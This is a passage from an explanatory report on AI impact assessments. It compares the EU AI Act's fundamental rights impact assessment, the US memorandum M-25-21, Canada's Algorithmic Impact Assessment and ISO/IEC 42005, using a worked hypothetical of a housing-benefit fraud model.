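# AI impact assessments: what they contain and how law makes deployment depend on them

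## What an impact assessment is, and how deployment can depend on it

An AI impact assessment is a written examination of how a particular use of an AI system may benefit or harm people, groups and society, and of what the organisation responsible will do about the harms. The organisation normally writes it before the system goes into use. Canada has required its federal departments to complete such assessments since 2019. The White House budget office requires them of US federal agencies for higher-stakes uses of AI, and the European Union will require them of many public bodies and some firms from December 2027. In all three cases, a system's use depends on the assessment existing. A deployment gate is a rule or technical check that forbids or prevents use until a stated condition is met, and gates vary considerably in how much use they can prevent.

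An impact assessment examines a particular use of an AI system, while a model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tests. A hospital might use the same language model to draft letters and to rank job applicants. One evaluation could serve for both, but the two uses need separate impact assessments because they put different people at risk. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the US budget office's memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies, lists pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as separate duties.

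A bias audit is narrower still. It compares a system's results across groups, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a hiring tool recommends. A tool can pass a bias audit and still be useless, intrusive or impossible to appeal against. A risk register is a running list of what might go wrong, usually with an owner and a countermeasure for each entry. Organisations keep registers for their own management, and the entries include lawsuits and outages as well as harms to outsiders. Both documents can supply material for an impact assessment, but neither has to include a judgement on whether the use should go ahead.

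Impact assessment is harder to distinguish from risk assessment, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) finds that EU legislation on digital matters does not distinguish between the two.

### Where the form comes from

AI impact assessments are modeled on those in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects before going ahead, but left the decision to the agency. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency that had written a thorough statement could therefore build a road despite the harm it would do, while a court could halt even a harmless road if the agency had written no statement. Much of the law on AI assessments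 likewise requires the document but lets whoever wrote it decide whether to deploy the system.

Privacy law adopted the idea of impact assessment. Since 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Companies meanwhile developed human rights impact assessments for projects abroad, such as one for a mine in Eritrea in 2014. Mantelero traces the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the EU's AI Act to both. The European Parliament secured the FRIA in negotiation. In Mantelero's view, the European Commission had promised in its original proposal to protect fundamental rights but had not built that protection into the proposal's model of risk.

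### The terms, in one example

Most of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act. Suppose a software firm sells a tool for ranking job applications, and a public hospital buys it to shortlist nurses. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, the firm is the provider because it developed the tool and markets it under its own name, and it would still be the provider if it gave the tool away. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The tool's intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Here that purpose is ranking applicants, so using the scores to choose which nurses to dismiss would fall outside it.

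The tool is a high-risk AI system because the Act lists recruitment in Annex III, while the hospital's spam filter is not high-risk. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU product law, such as certain medical devices. US policy has a comparable category, high-impact AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system can be in that category even with a human in the loop.

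The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If a recruiter rereads every application that the tool ranks low, fewer good nurses will be passed over, but a tired recruiter will still miss some. Whoever decides to deploy the tool accepts this residual risk, knowingly or not. Vought requires an official to accept it by signature.

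### Six forms of dependence

A rule can make the hospital's use of the tool depend on an assessment in roughly six ways. From weakest to strongest legal force, it can require someone to keep the assessment on file, notify a regulator of it, publish it, register the system, obtain approval, or stop using a system that has no assessment.

Nearly all these duties must be met before deployment. Mantelero sees this as a merit of the risk-based approach because it makes it possible to keep harmful applications off the market instead of judging conduct afterwards. The approach does seem to allow this, but a duty's timing cannot block a system unless somebody checks compliance before the system starts, and the weaker forms do not require anyone to check.

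The least a law can require is that an assessment be kept on file. The AI Act imposes this kind of duty on providers who conclude that their system, although it falls under a listed use, poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, such a provider must still document its reasoning before the system reaches the market, and national authorities should be able to request it. This document assesses only the system's legal class and is much slighter than a full impact assessment, but the mechanism would be the same for either. The provider alone decides whether its reasoning is good enough. An authority that requests the file two years later and finds none can act only after the fact.

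A notification rule requires the deployer to send its assessment results to a regulator without being asked, and the FRIA follows this model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, the hospital in the example would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. Article 27 contains no waiting period and no power to refuse, so the hospital decides whether to use the tool and may begin once it has sent the results. A deployer that skips the assessment risks penalties under national law, which again come afterwards.

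*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the FRIA is a minimum, so national authorities may impose stricter scrutiny before deployment, but that states cannot add to the duties of providers, which the Act fully harmonises. If that reading is right, a country could replace notification with something closer to approval for its own public bodies, but not for the firms that supply them.

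Publishing impact assessments lets more people notice when one is bad or missing, and Canada relies on this. Government departments there complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire whose score places an automated decision system on one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to complete it at the start of design, and again before production to check that the answers still match what they built. They must then publish the final version on a government portal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that for systems at the second level or above, departments must also publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before production.

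The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended expanding the duty to complete an AIA to include publishing it before production. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* came to require both before production. The department still decides for itself whether to deploy the system. A union or a journalist who finds the published AIA unconvincing can embarrass the department, but has no power under the directive to block deployment.

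Registration makes an entry in an official database a condition of sale or use. Its advantage over publication is mostly practical, because a buyer or an inspector can look a system up and see at once if it is missing. In the EU, providers who have classified their own system out of the high-risk class must still register it and keep their reasoning on file. The EU shortened the form in 2026 but kept the duty. The start date for EU registration is disputed because the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, and registration is in Section 5. An entry shows only that the provider has filled in a form, and registration blocks a system in advance only if someone refuses to buy, host or connect it without an entry.

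When deployment requires approval, someone other than the system's developers, who may work in the same organisation, can block the system before it is used. Vought requires a reviewer from within the agency who took no part in development to comment on each impact assessment, and those comments must reach the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer cannot veto the system, so the official decides whether to deploy it.

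EU law requires an outside assessor for some high-risk AI systems. The assessor carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Providers carry out many of these assessments themselves, but where the Act requires an outside assessor, it is a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the purpose. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently come within the scope of notified bodies, so the hospital's ranking tool would not need one. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises, and notified bodies will do this work on its behalf before those systems reach the market. The assessor checks the product against legal requirements and does not examine how one hospital's use of it affects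 applicants for nursing posts.

A duty to stop using an AI system can apply after it is already running. Under M-25-21, a US agency must safely discontinue its own high-impact use of AI if that use does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices, which include the impact assessment. The duty applies without proof that the system harmed anyone. In the EU, a public authority decides whether to act, and it has two comparable measures, which the EU AI Act defines separately. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, and recall takes back or disables a system that deployers already have.

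That difference can change the order of the list. A stop rule is the strongest form on paper, but it binds only the systems within its scope, and under M-25-21 the agency that wants to use a system also determines whether it is high-impact. When the compliance deadline passed in April 2026, FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassification can be proper, but it is also the easiest way to avoid a strict rule. A modest duty to publish that applies to every system may well cover more systems than a strict rule that lets agencies decide which of their systems it covers.

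### Where the main regimes stand

As of December 2026, the US and Canadian government rules are in force, while the EU's high-risk duties are law but do not yet apply. Colorado's 2024 statute would have required annual impact assessments, but before it took effect the state replaced it with a law that does not require them, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law relies on notices to consumers and human review of adverse decisions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

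| Regime | What use depends on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses such as recruitment | Conformity assessment by or for the provider; for some deployers, a FRIA notified to the regulator | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Conformity assessment under product law; no FRIA | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessment with internal review and a signature | In force; agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply |
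| Canada's directive | Completed and published AIA | In force since April 2019 |
| Colorado | No impact assessment | Old law repealed in May 2026; new duties start on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus set the two EU dates. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The EU said in the preamble that the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards providers need to show compliance were late and the national authorities meant to supervise providers had been set up late.

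According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and Council rejected this and fixed the dates in the text. Providers therefore know when the duties start, but the standards may not be ready by then.

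The postponement also means that more systems may never need an assessment before deployment. If a provider lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt from the high-risk duties as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the software firm launches its ranking tool in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change the design, a private clinic could keep buying it with no assessment under the Act.

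## What an assessment should contain

If the law requires only a completed assessment before deployment, a bad one will suffice, so the required contents matter a great deal. The most detailed public list is in ISO/IEC 42005, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in May 2025. Article 27(1) of the AI Act and the US memorandum M-25-21 have shorter lists, and each omits items that the other includes.

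ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is 39 pages of guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It uses "should" where a standard with binding requirements would use "shall", so organisations cannot be certified against it. A firm can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, and use ISO/IEC 42005 for the impact assessments that such a system needs. The British edition of ISO/IEC 42005 includes a reminder that compliance does not give immunity from legal obligations.

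### A hypothetical case: picking claims for fraud checks

Suppose a city office that pays housing benefit has bought a model to choose which claims its investigators will check for fraud. The office receives 40,000 claims a year, of which 1,200 (3%) are fraudulent. The model flags 2,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent and 1,400 are legitimate. It therefore finds half of the fraudulent claims, and 70% of the claims it flags are legitimate.

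A minority group files 8,000 of the claims. Its members commit fraud at the same 3% rate as everyone else, but they receive 560 of the 1,400 wrongful flags. The model flags 7.2% of the group's honest claims (560 out of 7,760) and 2.7% of all other honest claims (840 out of 31,040). An honest claimant from the group is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged.

### The elements of ISO/IEC 42005

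**Scope and intended use.** ISO's final draft of January 2025 lets an organisation assess either a whole system or one component that users work with directly, and suggests recording the organisation's own role, such as model provider or service provider. If several AI systems feed into each other, the organisation should consider whether to assess them together. The housing office's model may well take input from other software, perhaps a program that reads scanned payslips. A misread payslip could cause a wrongful flag, and an assessment of the model alone would miss that error.

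The standard then has separate headings for the system's purpose, intended uses and unintended uses. The office might write that the model ranks all housing-benefit claims and that the 2,000 with the highest scores each year go to an investigator, who may ask for documents. It might add that nobody may refuse or stop a payment because of the score. A colleague who reads this can tell when someone is misusing the model. "The system supports efficient benefits administration" is too vague for that, because hardly any use of the model would contradict it. Under unintended uses, the office should name the likely ones, such as passing scores to the police or using them to choose which council tenants to evict.

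**System description.** This entry should give the supplier, the version, the inputs, the form of the output and the point at which a person takes over, so that an outsider can identify the system the office assessed. It should also record the settings the office chose. The figure of 2,000 flags, for example, probably reflects a cut-off that somebody set to match the number of investigators, rather than a property of the model. A stricter cut-off would mean fewer honest people under investigation and more fraud missed. Offices that copy the vendor's marketing text, such as "advanced fraud analytics powered by AI", tend to leave out these settings, so readers can't see that the office had a choice.

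**Data and their quality.** ISO has separate headings for describing the data and for their quality. M-25-21 is more specific. It requires a summary of the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, along with an explanation of how the data were collected and prepared and why they are fit for the purpose. Where applicable, the summary must also describe what the data include about classes of people whom federal law protects from discrimination.

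The assessment of a fraud model should above all explain where the model's examples of fraud came from, which is probably past investigations. If investigators used to check the minority group more often than others, they will have caught more of its frauds, and a model trained on their files would tend to flag that group more often. That could produce the disparity in the example even though the true fraud rates are equal. An entry stating that the data are "accurate, complete and representative" would hide the problem. The entry should also say how the office knows that 3% of claims are fraudulent. An office that checks only flagged claims will never find the 600 frauds that the model misses, so to know the rate it must at some point have checked a random sample.

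**The model.** The standard treats algorithms and models separately, and for each calls for a description of what the organisation uses and how it was developed. A buyer often doesn't know how the vendor developed them. In that case, the assessment should list what the vendor declined to disclose and what the buyer did instead. Under Vought's separate rules on testing, an agency without access to the code, model or data must test in another way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

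An accuracy figure on its own is close to worthless, because 97% of claims are honest and a model that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. The vendor may truthfully advertise that the housing model is 95% accurate, since it handles 38,000 of the 40,000 claims correctly. It flags 600 frauds and leaves 37,400 honest claims alone. The office needs the share of fraud that the model finds (50%), the share of flags that are wrong (70%), and the rate of wrongful flags in the minority group and outside it (7.2% and 2.7%).

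ISO divides the **deployment setting** into geographical area and languages, and the complexity and constraints of the environment. An entry such as "The system will operate within the municipality" gives almost none of this information. If the vendor trained the model on another city's claims, the model may treat rents that are normal locally as suspiciously high. People who complete the form in their second language may make more mistakes, which the model may treat as signs of fraud. The assessment should also cover staffing. Five investigators would each have 400 flagged claims a year, or about eight a week, and the office can say whether that leaves time to look at a case properly.

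**Affected parties.** The standard distinguishes people whom the system affects directly from other interested parties, who include anyone who believes that a decision affects them. For the office, those directly affected include claimants, the partners and children who live with them, and the investigators whose work the model directs. Other interested parties include landlords and people who are entitled to benefit but do not apply because they fear an investigation. The entry has to name the minority group and give its size, 8,000 claims a year. If it lists only "citizens", nobody will think to count wrongful flags by group, so the disparity will remain unknown.

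**Benefits and harms.** This entry should state how large each benefit and harm is and whom it affects. In the example, the benefit is 600 frauds found in a year, and it goes mainly to the public purse. The harm is 1,400 honest claims under investigation, and its severity depends on what an investigation involves. A request for one more bank statement is a nuisance, but if the office stops payment during the check, some households will miss their rent. ISO defines impacts as falling on individuals, groups and societies, so the entry should also cover the unequal burden on the minority group and any loss of trust in the benefits system among its members. Entries such as "There may be some risk of bias, which is low" are common, but they leave out the facts that any rating must rest on.

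**Failures and misuse.** A system can do harm because it fails or because people misuse it. The headings in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the Australian edition of the standard, show that the example template treats the two separately. A failure at the housing office might be a software update that raises every score overnight, or a faulty match that merges the records of two people with the same name. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, an investigator might treat a flag as proof of guilt and look only for evidence to support it. A claimant might also learn what the model looks for and word a false claim accordingly. The definition seems to exclude claimants, since they are not intended users, but the office should still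 record the risk. An entry such as "Staff have received training, so we anticipate no misuse" does not assess the risk, because the people who misuse such systems have usually had the training.

**Safeguards.** Under the last heading, measures to address harms and benefits, the office needs to state who will do what, by when, and how it will know whether each measure works. It could keep paying claimants while it checks them, count wrongful flags by group every month, and name an officer who must suspend the model if the gap between groups exceeds a set limit. Saying instead that "a human remains in the loop", as many assessments will, would achieve less here than it appears to, because the human review itself burdens claimants. Even if the investigators never made a mistake, all 1,400 honest claimants would still be investigated.

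### Who does the work and who signs

ISO recommends that the organisation assign responsibility for each part of the assessment, including setting the scope, finding the resources, dealing with interested parties, reporting the results and arranging approval. The organisation should choose people with the right experience and access to the information. At the housing office, the manager who bought the model knows most about it but also has the most to lose from a critical assessment. The standard does not resolve this difficulty. The manager can reasonably supply the facts, but somebody else should draft the entries on harm.

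The standard also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A sensitive use can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, while a restricted use is constrained by laws, the organisation's own policies or its contracts. Use of the housing model would be sensitive, and it would also be restricted if, say, the vendor's licence forbade combining its scores with police data. The law firm CMS explains in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that organisations should base the thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document what happens when a use crosses one, such as escalation or further review. An organisation that reserves full assessments for high-risk systems should write down what it counts as high-risk, and it can use a shorter assessment to identify those systems.

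A threshold for approval is useful if staff can apply it without a meeting. For example, the office might require the head of the benefits service to approve any AI system that can delay or reduce a payment to a household. A rule such as "Significant systems require appropriate escalation" doesn't define "significant" or "appropriate", so staff in a hurry can decide for themselves whether a system needs approval.

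A separate clause covers approval. Nemko, a certification company, summarises it as a formal process that leads the organisation to modify or discontinue systems with unacceptable risks before deployment. This process can stop a deployment, but the organisation sets it up, decides which risks are unacceptable, and breaks no ISO rule if it ignores the process.

### The two official lists

Article 27(1) is binding on the deployers it covers, and its list is much shorter. In the copy of the Act that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, keeps online, the assessment consists of six items:

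- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
- (b) the period and frequency of use;
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- (e) how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
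- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Some guides list seven elements. Agent Liability EU, an online compliance guide, gets to seven by listing mitigation and complaints separately, but the law includes both in point (f).

Point (f) covers only measures to take once a risk has materialised, which is narrower than "mitigation" suggests. The only preventive measure on the list is human oversight, in point (e). On a literal reading, the housing office could satisfy Article 27(1) with a good complaints desk and a plan for correcting mistakes, without reducing the 1,400 wrongful flags. The office could easily complete most of the other entries from the work above. It would describe its route from claim to investigation, state that it runs the model all year on every claim, name the minority group, and set out the risk of wrongful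 investigation with the rates for each group. It would not have to describe the training data or the model, which the AI Act treats mainly as the provider's responsibility.

The American list would not bind a city, since M-25-21 applies to federal agencies. A federal agency that used the same model as a principal basis for its decisions would have to presume the use high-impact, because the memorandum lists detecting fraud against government services as a presumed case. The memorandum requires the assessment to contain seven things: purpose and expected benefit; data and model capability; potential impacts; a schedule for reassessment; costs; the results of independent review; and a signature accepting the risk. It also requires human oversight, appeals and public feedback as minimum practices, but separately from the assessment.

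The letters in the table are those of the two official texts.

| Element | ISO/IEC 42005 (guidance) | AI Act, Article 27(1) | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | Yes | Yes (a) | Yes (A) |
| Unintended uses | Yes | No | No |
| System description | Yes | Only the deployer's process (a) | No separate item |
| Data and their quality | Yes | No | Yes (B) |
| Model | Yes | No | Capability only (B) |
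| Deployment setting | Yes | Process, period and frequency (a, b) | No separate item |
| Affected people | Yes | Yes (c) | Only through effects on the public's rights (C) |
| Benefits | Yes | No | Yes (A) |
| Harms | Yes | Yes (d) | Yes (C) |
| Failures and foreseeable misuse | Yes | No separate item | No separate item |
| Safeguards | Yes | Human oversight; response if harm occurs (e, f) | Planned mitigation (C) |
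| Comparison with not using AI | No heading | No | Yes (A, C) |
| Consultation of affected people | Contact with "interested parties" | No | Separate duty to offer a way to give feedback |
| Independent review | No heading | No | Yes (F) |
| Cost | No heading | No | Yes (E) |
| Environment | No heading; brief mentions elsewhere | No | No |
| Sign-off | Yes | No | Yes (G) |

### What the lists leave out

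Article 27(1) is entirely about harm, so a regulator who reads the housing office's FRIA would learn about the 1,400 wrongful flags but might learn nothing about the 600 frauds. On balance this omission looks like a mistake, although there is a respectable reason for it. People hold rights against the state partly so that officials cannot trade them away for savings, and an assessment that weighed fraud recovered against discrimination suffered would invite that trade. But European courts normally ask whether an interference with a right is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and nobody can answer that without knowing how far the system serves the aim. A deployer can fix the omission by adding a paragraph on this, though the law does not require one.

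The absence of alternatives is more serious. M-25-21 requires the agency to compare the AI with its existing processes and describe the impacts of not using AI. Suppose the office's alternative is to check 2,000 claims at random. It would expect to find 60 frauds instead of the 600 it finds with the model, and to investigate 1,940 honest claims instead of 1,400. With the model, the office finds ten times as many frauds and investigates 540 fewer honest claims, which seems like a strong case for using it.

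Random checks would fall on about 388 of the minority group's honest claims, while the model flags 560. The model therefore leads to 172 more wrongful investigations a year in that group and 712 fewer among everyone else. An assessment that examined only the model would show the disparity, but not that introducing the model had made the minority group worse off in absolute terms. The comparison also shows an advantage of the model, since the office would have to check 20,000 claims at random to find the same 600 frauds, and nearly all the people it investigated would be honest. A careful office would also consider a third option, such as matching claims against tax records, before choosing.

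Under all three lists, an assessment can be complete without consultation with affected people. ISO recommends contact with interested parties who can contribute, but its examples are research and development, marketing and sales, security and operations, legal staff and labour representatives, nearly all of whom work for the organisation. Vought requires agencies to give end users and the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", so an agency can simply wait for comments. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer organisation, argues for involving affected people in the FRIA. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers that has no official force, treats participation as a separate topic within the method.

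Consultation can supply facts that the office does not have, although the usual objection is that it is slow and attracts people who oppose the system anyway. Members of the minority group might explain that several families often share an address, or that many of them have irregular earnings, and the model could be treating either as a sign of fraud. A statistician could find the disparity in the records without their help but might take much longer to find its cause.

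Only M-25-21 requires independent review. CECU describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template, and the text of Article 27 supports this. The reviewer under M-25-21 is a colleague without a veto, but a reviewer with access to the case files could still recalculate the wrongful-flag rates in an afternoon and would notice if the assessment had quoted only the 95% accuracy figure.

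Cost is also an American requirement, and it is defined narrowly. Vought requires a summary of direct costs and expected savings. The housing office needs about 3.3 investigations to find each fraud with the model and about 33 with random checks, so the model could save a good deal in staff time even after its licence fee. This calculation leaves out costs to claimants. If an honest claimant loses a day's pay to collect documents, the assessment will include that loss only if someone lists it as a harm, because the agency does not pay it.

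The environment hardly features. ISO mentions environmental harm in the introduction to the standard but doesn't give the environment its own heading among the elements, and neither official list mentions it. For a small model that scores 40,000 claims a year, one sentence stating that the energy use is negligible would be enough. The omission would matter more for a large language model that answers millions of enquiries, where energy use could affect the choice between systems.

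### The official template and the civil-society guide

The AI Act requires the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for the FRIA, but as of December 2026 it has published only a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. A draft explanatory notice covers points such as who must carry out the assessment and when.

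Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission also plans to offer it as an automated online tool. The template will therefore have more influence over what assessments contain than any standard has. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). Unless its questions go further than its headings, many deployers will probably leave out benefits, alternatives and costs, since people rarely add sections to a compulsory form.

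ENNHRI (2025), a statement by the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, recommended meaningful public consultation on the template. FRA (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, called for clear and consistent guidance on FRIAs, and the agency later contributed to the AI Office's draft. FRA names decisions on who receives public benefits, as in the housing office's case, among the sensitive uses in which AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights.

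*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, appeared eleven months before the official draft. It divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is mainly for public authorities, though any organisation can use it, and ECNL suggests similar voluntary assessments for lower-risk systems. The guide has no legal force, and a deployer who completes its questionnaire will still have to complete the AI Office's form.

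The guide's main addition to the legal list is a purpose for the assessment. ECNL considers it dangerous to reduce the FRIA to a checklist and wants a structured discussion of adverse impacts that informs the decision to deploy instead of justifying it afterwards. Article 27 requires only that the assessment come before first use, so a deployer can meet the deadline long after it has decided to deploy. If the housing office signs a five-year contract in March, trains its investigators in April and writes the assessment in May, the document will be on time under the Act. But the official who has to sign it will know that abandoning the model would mean paying for four years and ten months of a system that nobody uses.

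## How impacts are rated and a decision to deploy is reached

An assessment may list a dozen harms that vary widely in severity, and the official who signs it must decide whether to deploy the system. Most methods start by rating how severe and how likely each harm is. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), non-binding guidance from a human rights organisation of 46 states, divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is for a person who suffers it, scope is how many people suffer it and for how long, and reversibility is how fully those people can return to their previous situation.

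In the housing-benefit office, a request for one more bank statement is small in scale, and the claimant soon recovers. If a family loses its flat because the office stopped payment, the harm is much greater in scale, and paying the arrears later will not get the flat back.

Scope is easy to misjudge because a system can harm few people but a large proportion of a group. The Alan Turing Institute's early proposal for HUDERIA put harms to 10,000 people or fewer in the lowest band. Mantelero objects that a health system could then discriminate against all 5,000 of a country's patients with a rare disease and still get the lowest rating for the number of people affected. The 560 wrongful flags in the minority group would have been in the same band. The final text also includes exposure, the proportion of a group that the system harms, and gives the example of a poor community subject to a model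 that allocates public benefits. Mantelero uses exposure too, but counts it towards likelihood instead of severity, so a team that mixed the two methods could count it twice.

### What an average hides

| Claimants | Honest claims | Wrongful flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 7,760 | 560 | 7.2% |
| Everyone else | 31,040 | 840 | 2.7% |
| All | 38,800 | 1,400 | 3.6% |

The overall rate of 3.6% is close to the majority's rate because the majority files four in five of the honest claims. The overall rate would be the same if the model wrongly flagged both groups at the same rate, which would give the minority 280 wrongful flags instead of 560, or if all 1,400 wrongful flags fell on the minority and investigators looked into 18% of its honest claims.

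Random checks would put 5% of honest claims under investigation, so the average makes the model look like an improvement for everyone. Only the separate rates show that the minority group is worse off than it would be under random checks.

Under HUDERIA, assessors also consider how harm accumulates over time. If an honest household claims every year and each year's result is independent of the last, its chance of at least one wrongful investigation in five years is 31% in the minority group and 13% outside it. In practice the results would not be independent, because the circumstances that trigger a flag one year will probably trigger another the next. Fewer households would then face an investigation, but some would face one every year. An assessor needs the rates for each group, and preferably some idea of how often the same people are investigated again, before choosing any label or number.

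### Canada's points system

Canada's AIA converts answers into points. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat dated 28 May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. Points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and points from the mitigation questions, which cover safeguards, add up to a separate mitigation score.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
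|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 |

The tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum of 77, which requires 62 points. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw impact score, determines the impact level. Level I, up to 25%, means that the system has hardly any impact. Level II runs from 26% to 50% and level III from 51% to 75%. Anything higher is level IV, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes as very high impact.

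The Secretariat lets anyone reuse the questionnaire, so the housing office could try it. If the office earns no deduction, a raw score of 84 out of 169 (49.7%) puts the model at level II, and a score of 87 (51.5%) puts it at level III. Scores of 85 and 86 fall between 50% and 51%, and the instructions do not explain how to round them.

Now suppose the raw score is 98, or 58%. With 61 or fewer mitigation points, the score is unchanged and the model is at level III. With 62, the score falls to 83.3, or 49.3%, and the model drops to level II. Further points don't reduce the score any more, and the deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

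The level determines how strict the directive's requirements are, including those for human involvement in decisions and for peer review. The department may deploy a system at any level, even level IV, once it has met the requirements for that level.

The weights are open to question. Questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would score 52 points on them, or 31% of the total. That alone would not put it above level II, although such a system would normally score points elsewhere too. Mantelero calculated that at most 20 of the 126 points in an older version concerned fundamental rights. He also found no evidence for the choice of 80% and 15%, which the current version keeps.

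The instruction for unknown answers seems plainly mistaken. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where a low score means no credit, but for questions about risk it rewards departments for not knowing. An office that had never counted how many people in each group were wrongly flagged could get a lower risk score than one that had counted and found a disparity.

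### A published assessment at level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model used for employment insurance (unemployment benefit). When new information arrives about a claim, officers recalculate the benefit. They face about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number exceeded 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can close cases where the model predicts no change, so that officers can concentrate on the rest. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" cases by hand and recalculate a claim if the claimant enquires about it.

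The assessment has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which puts the model at level I. At that level a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. Eighteen of the 30 points come from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. The department rated the effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", and each rating added one point.

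The department gave thin reasons for its ratings. To explain those for rights and dignity, it pasted in a paragraph about easing officers' workload, which it also used for four other answers. That benefit to officers does not explain why claimants' rights are safe. The department gave a better answer on economic interests, acknowledging that the model might wrongly close the file of somebody who is owed more money and reporting that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. That figure is ambiguous, but if it means that 90% of the closed cases needed no change, the programme would wrongly close 10,000 of every 100,000 cases it closed, including some belonging to people the department had underpaid. The department also answered that the system interfaces with other IT systems and, later, that it is closed and connects to no others.

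The department answered no when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although many of them had lost their jobs. According to Mantelero, a yes was worth three points in the older tool, out of a maximum of 126. If both figures apply to the version the department used, answering yes would have raised the score from 24% to 26% and put the model in level II, which would have required a peer review.

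### Two methods built on rights

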